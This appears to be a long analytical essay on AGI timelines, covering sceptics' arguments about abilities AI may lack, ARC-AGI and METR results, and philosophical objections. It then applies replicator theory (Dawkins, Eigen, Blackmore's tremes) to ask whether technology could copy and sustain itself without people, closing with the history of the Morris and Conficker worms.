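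## Delays from abilities that AI may still lack

More chips and money help only if they pay for a method that can do the job. Many sceptics think current AI methods would fall short of human intelligence however much developers spent, because the methods lack some essential ability. They disagree about which ability it is, but their arguments have the same form:

1. General intelligence requires a certain ability.
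2. Current AI does not have it.
3. More data, computing power and training of the current kind will not supply it.
4. Inventing a method that does supply it will take a long time.

The conclusion depends on all four claims. People on both sides often agree that the ability matters and that AI is still weak at it. They mostly disagree about whether more training will supply it and how long a new method would take. Most respondents to the AAAI survey accepted the third claim, but that doesn't settle the fourth.

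| Missing ability | Critics who stress it | Milestones it could delay |
|---|---|---|
| A model of the physical world | Yann LeCun | HLMI, full automation of labour, Metaculus general AI |
| Reliable abstraction | Gary Marcus, François Chollet | All |
| Learning on the job over months | Dwarkesh Patel | HLMI, full automation of labour, LEAP's AGI, perhaps TED-AI |
| Judgment without quick feedback | Sayash Kapoor | All except Metaculus general AI |
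| Physical skill | Rodney Brooks | HLMI, full automation of labour, Metaculus general AI |

If AI lacks several of these abilities, different teams can work on them at the same time. The total delay is then roughly the time needed for the hardest one, unless one ability depends on another.

A small change of opinion about a missing ability can move a median forecast by several years. Suppose a forecaster expects TED-AI in about 2028 if current methods are enough, and in about 2035 if learning on the job requires a new method. Her median is about 2029 if she gives the later case a 40% chance, but about 2034 if she gives it 60%.

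### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta to start AMI Labs, a company that develops *world models*. A world model predicts what will happen after each possible action, so a machine can compare the results before it acts. LeCun considers large language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

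凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that in Seoul in October, Yann LeCun credited large language models with excellent results in coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but argued that most of the real world is much harder to predict. He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions. In late November he repeated that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence, according to 新浪网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

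LeCun has supported this view for years by comparing the amount of data that models and children receive. A large language model learns from about 30 trillion tokens of text, or roughly 10^14 bytes, which is more than anyone could read in a lifetime. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes per second, so the child has also received about 10^14 bytes through sight alone.

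But bytes are a poor measure of how much a learner can use. People born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still develop general intelligence. LeCun could answer that they learn about the physical world through touch and movement, which a text model cannot do. Leading developers also train their models on images, and often on sound and video, so a limit on what models can learn from text alone may have little effect on when AGI arrives.

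LeCun has previously underestimated how much information text contains about physical objects. In a January 2022 podcast, he gave the example of an object that moves when someone pushes the table it is on. He thought no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly, though answering a question about a table is much easier than driving a car.

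LeCun may still be right that machines need a new design to handle the physical world as well as people do. That would delay HLMI, but an AI researcher that works entirely on computers could arrive first.

### Reliable abstraction

Gary Marcus, a psychologist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do not reliably learn general rules. In one early experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he tested it on odd numbers, which end in 1, it still put a 0 at the end. A person would have learned the rule "copy the number" and applied it to any digit. Marcus has long recommended combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

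Marcus's recent criticism is more about reliability and money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), he allowed that language models might be improving but doubted they would become reliable fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars companies are investing. He could be right even if AGI arrives by 2035, because investors may not wait that long.

François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded ARC Prize, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. His ARC-AGI tests therefore use problems the system has not seen before. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent must work out how to play an unfamiliar game.

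*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes games in which the agent sees, at each step, a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or goal. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number taken by people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means the agent completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

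| Month in 2026 | System | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| December | Tufa Labs, winner of the offline competition | 72.56% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra, special set-up | 100% |

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that Opus 4.8, the model before Opus 5, had scored only 1.5%. The December results come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which also reports that the best competition score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% in a year.

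Models struggled with ARC-AGI-3 at first partly because they forgot earlier parts of a game. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported results from letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up. Even the standard set-up used for GPT-6 Astra in September lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

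Zeng and colleagues also reached about 99% on the public games without changing the models. Their software made a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it. They used a stronger model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better score, which raised the result somewhat. The method resembles what Marcus recommends, since the program states the rules explicitly. He can fairly say that the symbols helped, but adding them took months rather than decades.

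In 2024, Chollet was very critical of language models and said OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). But in 2025 he shortened his own forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five, because newer models could adapt to problems they had not seen. He has also said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

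AI took five years to reach human level on the first ARC-AGI test of abstraction, less than two on the second and less than one on the third. By this measure, the remaining gap is getting harder to find. Developers may have tuned their systems to this style of puzzle, and the games in the third test respond immediately to every action. Even so, these tests no longer support the view that a lack of abstraction will delay AGI by decades.

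### Learning on the job over months

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks the main obstacle is that models do not improve with experience as employees do. In a June 2025 essay, he compared using them to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners who each get one try. After each attempt, the teacher gives the next student notes on what went wrong. Better notes would not help much, because people learn to play by practising.

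Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any office job as easily as a person does. In December 2025 he predicted that companies would soon release something they called continual learning, but that matching human learning might take another five to ten years. He also argued that companies would not spend so much on training models to use particular programs if the models were close to learning such skills by themselves. But companies might spend the money even then, since teaching a common skill once could be cheaper than having millions of copies learn it separately.

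An AI can retain experience by writing notes or by changing the numbers inside its network. Notes are easy to make and correct, but they hold only what the AI can put into words, and the AI has to find the right note later. Changing the network could capture skills that are hard to describe. But new training can damage old skills, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*, because the same numbers store both. A company serving many clients would also have to keep each client's secrets out of the network that the others used.

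AI systems can already learn a lot over short periods by keeping notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, using an open model and a single graphics card. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, which they could read later. The developers did not train the model on the test games, so everything it learned about the games was in its files or its current context.

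The whole run took nine hours, while someone six months into a job has about a thousand hours of experience. Feedback in a business is also much less clear than in a game. The AI-run shop in San Francisco that Huxiu described had four months to learn, and it lost money. A better test would give an agent the same job for six months and measure whether its work improved between the first month and the sixth.

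If Patel is right about the ability and the time needed, AGI as LEAP defines it would probably arrive between 2031 and 2036. That is late compared with the AI Futures Project's forecasts but well before 2050, the LEAP experts' conditional median. Patel has also pointed out that progress could be sudden once AI learns this way, because copies doing different jobs could combine what they learned.

### Judgment without quick feedback

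Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to decisions such as which research project to fund, because the result may take a year to appear and may still be ambiguous. METR tested two kinds of judgment in the November 2026 study by Kinniment and colleagues.

In the first test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring and anticipating how the measurement could mislead. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But the best designs had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Apparently, a design could meet METR's minimum standard without its researchers considering it useful.

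In the second test, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, which METR (2026) had already used to evaluate Opus 5.5 in September. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) introduced the dataset to test reasoning about questions that have no agreed answer. People rated criticisms of an argument instead of its conclusion, so the dataset didn't need agreed answers.

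The dataset contains 951 criticisms of 442 positions, on subjects such as ethics, politics and AI safety. Expert raters judged how central, strong and correct each criticism was, and gave it an overall score. One way to grade a model is to count how often it ranks two criticisms of the same position in the wrong order, giving more weight to large errors.

One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection is poor because that premise is only about what Dahlia believes. A better objection is that the second premise brings in morality, since it implies that all her moral beliefs are true. Claude Opus 4 rated the poor objection's strength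 0.9 out of 1, while the three human raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.1.

The human standard also has weaknesses. Emery Cooper rated almost every criticism, and a few colleagues rated some of them, so a model could lose points for reasonable disagreement with a small group. A model could also get too high a score by recognising the raters' style, because the long criticisms they wrote themselves were nearly always strong.

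Cooper and colleagues found that more capable models generally did better, which suggests that further progress will help. But letting the models reason at length usually did not help, although it had greatly improved results in coding and mathematics. This is some evidence that skills learned from problems with checkable answers do not fully carry over to other tasks.

METR (2026) found a similar contrast when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model solved several of METR's hardest software tasks, which no public model it had tested could solve, but on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. By September, Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but METR (2026) still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

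Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, told *MIT Technology Review* that he was not surprised by models' weakness on open-ended tasks. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. If judgment improves much more slowly than coding, the forecasts of a SAR in 2027 are too early. Models went from clearly below the bar to borderline above it within a year, which makes a delay of decades look unlikely, but two observations are not enough to set a date.

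### Physical skill

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asked general-purpose language models to control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. It reported in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could easily be from about 50% to 70%. Even so, the result is surprisingly good for a general-purpose model if LeCun is right about the gap between language and the physical world.

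A model built for robots did better at a narrower job. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) described a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. At that rate, the robot fails once in every 25 attempts on average and has only about a two-in-three chance of succeeding ten times in a row. A factory that could tolerate one failure in a thousand would need a failure rate 40 times lower. Until then, someone would have to stay nearby to fix mistakes.

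The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that robots will not learn to use their hands well from videos, because videos contain no information about touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and developers have no store of touch data comparable to the text on the internet.

But they can build one. A thousand robots working 16 hours a day would collect nearly 6 million hours of experience a year, or as many waking hours as 365 children have in their first four years. Robots do not yet learn as much from an hour as children do, and their sensors are worse, so that much experience may not be enough. Even so, the shortage looks more like a problem of cost and time than a permanent barrier. It would delay HLMI and full automation of labour without affecting SAR, TED-AI or LEAP's AGI.

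### Claims that AI has already overtaken

The most important sceptical claim that turned out to be wrong is that language models could not produce new mathematics. In 2021, critics called these models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they stitched together pieces of their training text without understanding it. In 2026, AI proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which a system that only stitched text together could not have done. Whether a model understands a proof is still an open philosophical question, but the answer does not affect whether the proof is correct.

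Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. A year later, Noam Chomsky and two colleagues suggested in the *New York Times* that a language model might take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John would not talk to anyone. Readers tried the sentence on ChatGPT, which correctly interpreted it to mean that other people could not talk to John.

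In cases like these, a critic picks a task that seems to require an ability AI lacks, and AI then does the task. Either AI had the ability or the task did not require it. In December 2024, Marcus agreed to a more demanding test in a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Marcus loses if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, including mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-level discovery. With ten tasks, one unexpected shortcut is less likely to decide the result.

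Some sceptical claims remain true. Models still make mistakes that a careful employee would not, and LeCun is right that no car can yet drive itself everywhere.

### Arguments that AGI is impossible or intractable

If AGI is impossible, AI will never gain the missing ability. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that computers cannot acquire human skill, because they can only follow explicit rules and skilled people do not follow rules that anyone could write down.

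His description of people was largely right, and the programs of the time did depend on rules that programmers wrote. But Alan Turing had already answered the general argument in 1950. He distinguished rules that a person consciously follows from laws that describe how a person's body and brain work, and pointed out that the absence of such rules does not show that there are no such laws. A computer running a neural network follows exact rules of arithmetic, but nobody has to write down the rules of the skill the network learns.

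Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, replied to an early version of Dreyfus's argument in a 1968 memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*. In later editions of his book, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks avoided some of his objections, but he doubted that a network could generalise as people do without a similar body and needs. A network that generalises differently might have an intelligence unlike ours, but it only has to do the work to meet the milestones.

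In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that no computer can match human intelligence. They reason that human intelligence arises from the brain and body, which form a complex system, and that no mathematical model can predict such a system accurately enough. Computers, they argue, can only run mathematical models.

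The philosopher David Chalmers had defended the opposite view in *The Singularity* (2010), arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation will be intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith deny that such an emulation is possible. Even if they are right, a machine may not need to model a brain to do what a brain does. They had expected that machines would remain unable to converse like humans, but in a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who talked to a person and to GPT-4.5 for five minutes picked the AI as the human 73% of the time. GPT-4.5 did this without a model of a brain, although a five-minute chat is much easier than a long working relationship.

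A third argument comes from the theory of computation. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues consider a learner that receives examples of how people behave in different situations. It must produce a program of limited size that behaves like a human noticeably more often than chance. They prove that any fast method guaranteed to do this could also solve a problem that computer scientists believe no fast method can solve. If that belief is correct, no fast method can be guaranteed to learn humanlike behaviour from examples.

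Michael Guerzhoy replied in 2024 that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof allows the examples to follow almost any pattern, including extremely difficult ones, but human behaviour may have a structure that makes it easier to learn. The proof also ignores that particular learning systems tend to find some patterns more easily than others. Similarly, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that training a network of just three artificial neurons is intractable in the worst case, yet engineers routinely train networks with billions of connections. To repair the argument, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

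### Scepticism about speed and scale

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) considers the view that AI will soon automate most AI research, become far better than people at virtually every cognitive task, and transform the world shortly afterwards. Each prediction combines a direction of change with a claim about its speed and scale. Williams leans towards scepticism, but thinks sceptics should now argue about how fast and how much AI will change the world.

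Williams uses the term *responsible AI scepticism* for a view that accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle reproduce whatever human abilities depend on. Such a sceptic can still expect AI to improve itself more slowly, to be uneven in its abilities and to change society gradually. Patel fits this description well, since he expects AI to learn on the job eventually and disagrees mainly about when. Landgrebe and Smith do not, because they also reject the idea that AI is heading towards such abilities.

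One general reason Williams gives for scepticism is that extraordinary events are rare, so people should start with a low probability that the largest transformation in history will happen within a few years. This is a reasonable starting point, but the evidence can outweigh it. Superforecasters were similarly cautious in 2022 and badly underestimated progress in mathematics.

Williams thinks none of the sceptical arguments is conclusive, so responsible sceptics should accept that the faster forecasts might be right. He thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in society's decisions even if slower progress is more likely.

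## What information needs in order to be an independent replicator

Novella asked whether technology without true AI could ever be "truly independent of humanity", but he doubted that anyone could say exactly when that had happened. In *Memes and the Singularity*, he suggested that people might recognise the point only after technology had passed it. Evolutionary biology makes that point easier to identify, because biologists have worked out what information needs in order to spread and evolve. Information also needs energy and working machinery to copy it, which living things provide for themselves and computers do not.

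### What makes information spread

Richard Dawkins, a British evolutionary biologist, built his 1976 book *The Selfish Gene* around the idea of a *replicator*, which he later defined as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001). The book's chapter *The replicators* describes how the first one might have worked. Before life began, a large molecule in the sea attracted smaller molecules that matched its parts. These lined up along it and joined into a chain, which then split off and attracted smaller molecules of its own. Some copies contained mistakes, so there were soon several varieties, which competed for the smaller molecules once these became scarce.

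Dawkins argued that three properties make a variety common. *Longevity* gives each molecule more time to make copies. *Fecundity*, the speed of copying, usually matters more. He compared a molecule that copies itself once a week with one that does so every hour. With unlimited materials, the faster one would become almost 17 million molecules in a day, while the slower one would probably not have copied itself yet. The third property is *copying fidelity*. If one type makes a mistake in every tenth copy and another in every hundredth, the second will have about ten times as many perfect copies after 50 rounds of copying.

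Selection favours accurate copying even though evolution needs mistakes. Dawkins argued that nothing is trying to evolve. Accurate replicators outnumber inaccurate ones, and evolution happens anyway because molecules never copy themselves perfectly.

### How accurate copying has to be

For a replicator to spread, each copy must leave more than one successor on average. If this average is R, one copy becomes an average of R^n copies after n generations. When R is 0.9, a population of 1,000 shrinks to about one copy in 66 generations. When R is 1.1, one copy grows to an average of 1,000 in about 73 generations, but chance can end the line early. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model of random counts, a line that starts with one copy has about an 82% chance of dying out.

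Errors add another condition, because a badly damaged copy no longer carries the information. In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a replicator can be before errors destroy it. Suppose that it consists of L symbols and that copying changes each symbol with probability u. The probability that a whole copy is correct is then:

(1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−uL)

Let s be the selective advantage, meaning that the original sequence makes s copies for every one that a mutant makes. The original keeps its place in the population only if s × e^(−uL) is greater than 1, so its length must satisfy:

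L < ln(s) / u

This limit is called the *error threshold*. With s = 10 and u = 0.001, it is about 2,300 symbols. At that length only one copy in ten is perfect, which cancels the tenfold advantage. A sequence of 3,000 symbols would make a perfect copy only one time in twenty, so it would disappear among its mutants despite copying itself ten times as fast. Raising the advantage to 100 only doubles the limit, to 4,600 symbols, while cutting the error rate to a tenth raises the limit tenfold.

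RNA viruses, such as those that cause influenza and measles, show that the threshold matters in nature. They make roughly one error for every 10,000 to 1,000,000 letters they copy, and most have genomes of 3,000 to 30,000 letters. At the highest error rate, a tenfold advantage would allow a genome of about 23,000 letters. The formula assumes that every error is equally harmful, so a replicator can be longer if many of its errors make no difference.

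### Why digital information needs another source of variation

Computers copy so accurately that the error threshold hardly limits the length of a program. If a computer miscopies one bit in 10^15, a program with a tenfold replication advantage over its miscopied versions could be up to about 290 terabytes long, far longer than any real program.

The same accuracy leaves almost no variation for selection to act on. A one-megabyte program contains 8 million bits, so only one copy in 125 million would have an error, while the gut bacterium *E. coli* acquires a new mutation about once in every thousand divisions. Most random changes to an ordinary program also do nothing or stop it from working. Useful variation must therefore have another source. A program could be designed to change its own copies or combine parts of other programs, or a person or an AI could rewrite it.

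In a note to the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins called himself naïve for having supposed that harmful self-copying software would have to begin as an accidental error in a legitimate program. By then, two viruses written by programmers had infected his hard disk within a year.

Eigen's limit also applies to a program that changes its own copies. The limit can be written as uL < ln(s), where uL is the average number of errors in a copy. With a tenfold advantage (s = 10), a program of any length can survive an average of about 2.3 harmful changes per copy. If it changes much more than that, it loses useful features faster than selection can preserve them.

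### Blackmore's third replicator

The philosopher David Hull separated two roles in evolution that biologists had often confused. A *replicator* passes on its structure largely intact from copy to copy. An *interactor* interacts with its environment as a single unit, and how well it does affects how many times its replicators are copied. A dog's genes are replicators and the dog is an interactor. If the dog loses a leg, its puppies are still born with four, because the injury doesn't change the genes it passes on.

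Dawkins thought that genes were not the only replicators. In *Memes*, Dawkins (1976) gave the name *meme* to whatever spreads when people imitate one another, such as tunes, fashions and ways of making pots. His later notes give the example of a line Robert Burns wrote as "For auld lang syne", which most people now sing as "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins suspected that the hard consonants in "sake" are easy to hear when a crowd sings, so children learning the song pick up the wrong words even when only a few people are singing them. If he was right, the mistake spread because it was easy to hear, and it did not have to benefit the singers.

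Blackmore's 2010 essay *Temes* extended this account to a third replicator. Genes built bodies, and one kind of animal became so good at imitation that its brain began to copy memes. People then built computers to store and spread their memes, and she argued that computers were starting to copy, vary and select information themselves. In both cases, a product of one replicator became the copying machinery for the next. She first called the new replicators temes, short for technological memes, but renamed them *tremes* in 2014 because people kept misspelling the word, as she explains in *Genes, memes, and temes/tremes*.

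Blackmore defined a treme as "information copied, varied and selected by machine", and did not count people as machines. By this definition, a holiday photograph that friends share online is still a meme, since people took it and chose to pass it on. The definition doesn't require intelligence or consciousness, which Blackmore considers irrelevant to whether a new kind of evolution begins. If she is right, tremes could arrive without true AI.

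### The objection that memes are not replicators

Many researchers who study culture reject the second step of Blackmore's argument. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who build mathematical models of cultural evolution, wrote that "cultural variants are not replicators". They think culture can evolve even though people seldom copy ideas exactly. For example, a learner who averages the methods of nine teachers ends up with about a third of the random error of a learner who copies just one, although the result may match none of the nine methods.

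In 2000 the anthropologist Dan Sperber made a more basic objection, arguing that a true copy must get the information that makes it similar from the original. Laughter spreads, but the second person already knew how to laugh, so the first laugh only set off the second. Sperber thinks much of culture spreads this way, with people rebuilding ideas from hints and what they already know.

In 1976, Dawkins admitted that he was on "shaky ground" about copying fidelity, but argued that a meme is only the part of an idea shared by everyone who holds it. Two biologists may explain Darwin's theory in different words, but the differences are not part of the meme. In 1999, in a foreword to Blackmore's book *The Meme Machine*, he added that people often copy instructions rather than results. If a line of children each copy the previous child's drawing of a boat, the mistakes build up. If they teach one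 another to fold a paper boat, a child who folds carelessly can still pass on the right instruction, which is to fold to the middle. Sperber answered that the next child has to work out which fold was intended, using knowledge that did not come from the teacher.

John Wilkins, a philosopher of biology whose first papers were about memes, lost faith in them as he thought more about how culture evolves. In *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009), he complained that Blackmore's article on the third replicator had too much "handwaving". He had also objected that memes are not discrete and do not form lines of descent. Blackmore replied that some memes are discrete and some do form lines of descent.

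Sperber's objection is strong for ideas and stories, but it does not apply to most digital copying. A copied file gets every bit from the original, so it passes his test. If memes turn out not to be replicators, Blackmore loses her best precedent, but tremes could still exist as the second replicator instead of the third.

### The four parts of independence

Blackmore's definition covers copying, variation and selection. An independent replicator needs upkeep as well, and people must not be necessary for any of the four:

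- *Copying* is independent when new copies take their content from old ones and no person makes or orders them.
- *Variation* is independent when differences arise that later copies inherit, without a person designing them.
- *Selection* is independent when some variants leave more copies because of their own features, and no person has to choose or like them.
- *Upkeep* is independent when the copying machinery gets its energy, hardware and repairs without human work.

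An experiment at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory shows why upkeep is one of the requirements. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who commented on Blackmore's essay, described small robots that imitate one another's movements. They see and hear imperfectly, so their imitations vary, and each robot selects which observed behaviours to perform. Behaviours pass through many generations this way. Winfield thought the robots might be the closest thing yet to machines that run Blackmore's process, and she was tempted to agree. But the evolution stops if nobody recharges the robots, whose batteries Winfield said last only about an hour and a half.

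A practical test of independence is whether R stays at or above one, on average, after people stop helping. The test has to run long enough for machines to wear out, because a lot of software would pass for the first few hours, while the power was still on.

### Search engines and Novella's objection

Blackmore's best-known example of machines doing all three parts of evolution is Google, which copies web pages, selects those that suit a request and presents them in a new combination. Earlier searches can affect the ranking, but the lists of results do not form a line of descent, because each new list is not a modified copy of the last one. Producing a better list therefore does not give it more descendants.

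The web pages themselves are better candidates. Ilya Nosyrev, another commenter on the essay, pointed out that pages near the top of the search results reach far more computers, and that some get there because their structure exploits flaws in how the search engine ranks pages. A machine does then help determine which pages spread, but people wrote most of them, and the search engine was designed to predict what other people would want.

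Novella's objection to Blackmore was that "without humans the cycle of information is not really complete", since people supply its context and use. Of the four parts, this mainly concerns selection. The only basis for a search engine to rank one page above another is that people find some pages more useful. The objection seems right about the Google example, but it does not rule out tremes in general, because a replicator, such as an influenza virus, need not be useful to anyone. If programs competed for space in a computer's memory, the ones that copied themselves fastest would become common whether or not people wanted them.

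Blackmore conceded much of this in her 2010 reply to commenters. One reader had taken it as a sign of the third replicator that search engines and Wikipedia let him dig into a subject and connect ideas in ways he could not have imagined 15 years earlier. She answered that he was "still the one wanting and choosing the information", and that the crucial step would come when artificial systems searched for their own purposes. She thought the amount of information that machines copied, varied and selected by themselves was "tiny but growing". Her possible examples included spam websites generated by programs and computer worms abandoned by their creators.

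Blackmore was more confident by October 2018. *Memes and Tremes*, Nguyen-Robertson's report of a talk Blackmore gave in Melbourne, describes copying, variation and selection without people as "now a reality". One of the examples is Amazon and Google software that varies and selects advertisements according to each user's history. This does not answer Novella, because the advertisements that succeed are the ones people respond to.

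### Viruses, crops and Butler's machines

Nearly every replicator depends on something else. Genes need the machinery of a cell, and a strand of DNA left on a glass slide will not copy itself. Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin, who wrote a history of machines that reproduce, state in *Self-Reproducing Machines* that "no system is truly self-reproducing", because copying always involves a suitable environment. Zachar and Szathmáry (2010) go further and argue that something can validly be called a replicator only if its environment is specified. Dependence therefore cannot disqualify a replicator, or there would be none. The relevant test for Novella's question is whether a replicator depends on people.

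| Replicator | What copies it | Where variation comes from | What selects | What provides upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza in wild birds | Birds' cells | Copying errors | Spread among birds | Birds |
| Measles | Human cells | Copying errors | Spread among people | People |
| Wheat genes | Wheat cells | Mutations and breeders' crosses | Mostly farmers and breeders | Farmers |
| Designs of Butler's machines | People and other machines | Inventors | Usefulness to people | People |
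| Behaviour of Winfield's robots | Robots | Imperfect senses | Robots | People |

An independent replicator would go on being copied if people disappeared, even if it depended on other things. Influenza in wild birds is independent because, although the virus cannot copy itself outside a cell, birds would go on catching it without people. Measles would die out, because people are its only lasting host. A replicator can escape human control and still depend on people. Measles spreads even though people work hard to stop it. A computer worm can spread through machines whose owners want to be rid of it, but it needs people to keep those machines running.

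Wheat cells copy their genes without any help, but the plant depends on farmers to clear the weeds and sow the seed. In 1882 researchers at Rothamsted, an agricultural station in England, left part of a wheat field unharvested. Four years later only a few stunted plants remained. The genes were replicators throughout, but in that field R fell below one as soon as the farming stopped.

In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, applied the same reasoning to machines. He argued in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, that human use had done for machines what natural selection did for animals and plants. Watches, he wrote, had descended from bulky thirteenth-century clocks, and the small knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe was left over from older pipes, whose broad,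 flat base kept the hot bowl off the table.

Butler saw that his machines needed people for every part of this process. People would feed them, repair them, deliver their young and turn the dead ones into new machines. Until machines could reproduce in some way that was still hard to imagine, he wrote, they were "entirely dependent upon man for even the continuance of their species". In Hull's terms, the design is the replicator, and each clock or steam engine is an interactor. New engines are built from the drawings, so they inherit changes to the drawings but not dents in earlier engines.

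In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler suggested that machines might reproduce as a group. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, explains that he compared them to plants that rely on bees for pollination. No single machine would have to build a copy of itself if the machines together could build every kind of machine among them. Butler was not entirely serious, and told Darwin in a letter of 11 May 1872 that he had only wanted to show how a little ingenuity could defend an absurd proposition. But the comparison is a good one, because machines that needed only each other to reproduce could do so without people, just as flowers do with the help of bees.

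### What upkeep would require

In *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin write that a physical machine needs both *production closure*, the ability to make all its own parts, and *material closure*, the ability to gather all its raw materials from its surroundings, to reproduce without help. They call a complex physical machine with full material closure "a distant dream". A self-reproducing machine would also need a source of energy, a way to repair itself and a way to clear up or recycle dead parts. John von Neumann, the mathematician who designed the first detailed self-reproducing machine in the 1940s, avoided most of these problems by placing it in an imaginary grid where new parts appeared from nowhere.

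Software can spread very quickly because it can copy itself onto existing computers instead of building new ones. It still needs someone or something to replace those computers when they fail. To be independent over the long term, it would need machines that could run the mines, chip factories and power stations without people. These machines could reproduce as a group, as Butler imagined, and the software would not have to control them.

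Blackmore did not think tremes had reached this stage. In 2008 she wrote that they still needed people, but that people would become redundant if the machines that copied tremes could also reproduce themselves. She conceded in a 2010 essay that people were still needed, "not least to run the power stations". She also told a commenter that people might end up as little more than energy providers for a larger system, much as mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria, supply energy inside cells. Tremes could then evolve for a very long time without becoming independent, since their R would fall below one if people stopped supplying the power.

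## Whether technology without AI meets those requirements

No existing technology without a learned model meets all four requirements for an independent replicator, but several meet some of them. Computer worms copy themselves whether or not anyone wants them to, and programs in simulated worlds also vary and compete. All of them rely on people for electricity and hardware.

### Computer worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the first to spread widely on 2 November 1988. It reached perhaps 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. The worm often copied itself onto machines that already had it. The extra copies slowed those machines so much that administrators noticed the worm and removed it within days, so its rapid copying, which Dawkins calls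 fecundity, reduced its longevity.

Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, lasted much longer. It infected millions of computers in more than 190 countries. Security researchers cut it off from its creators, who then abandoned it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. About four years before the study, the number was more than five million, so Conficker was dying out, with infections halving roughly every two years.

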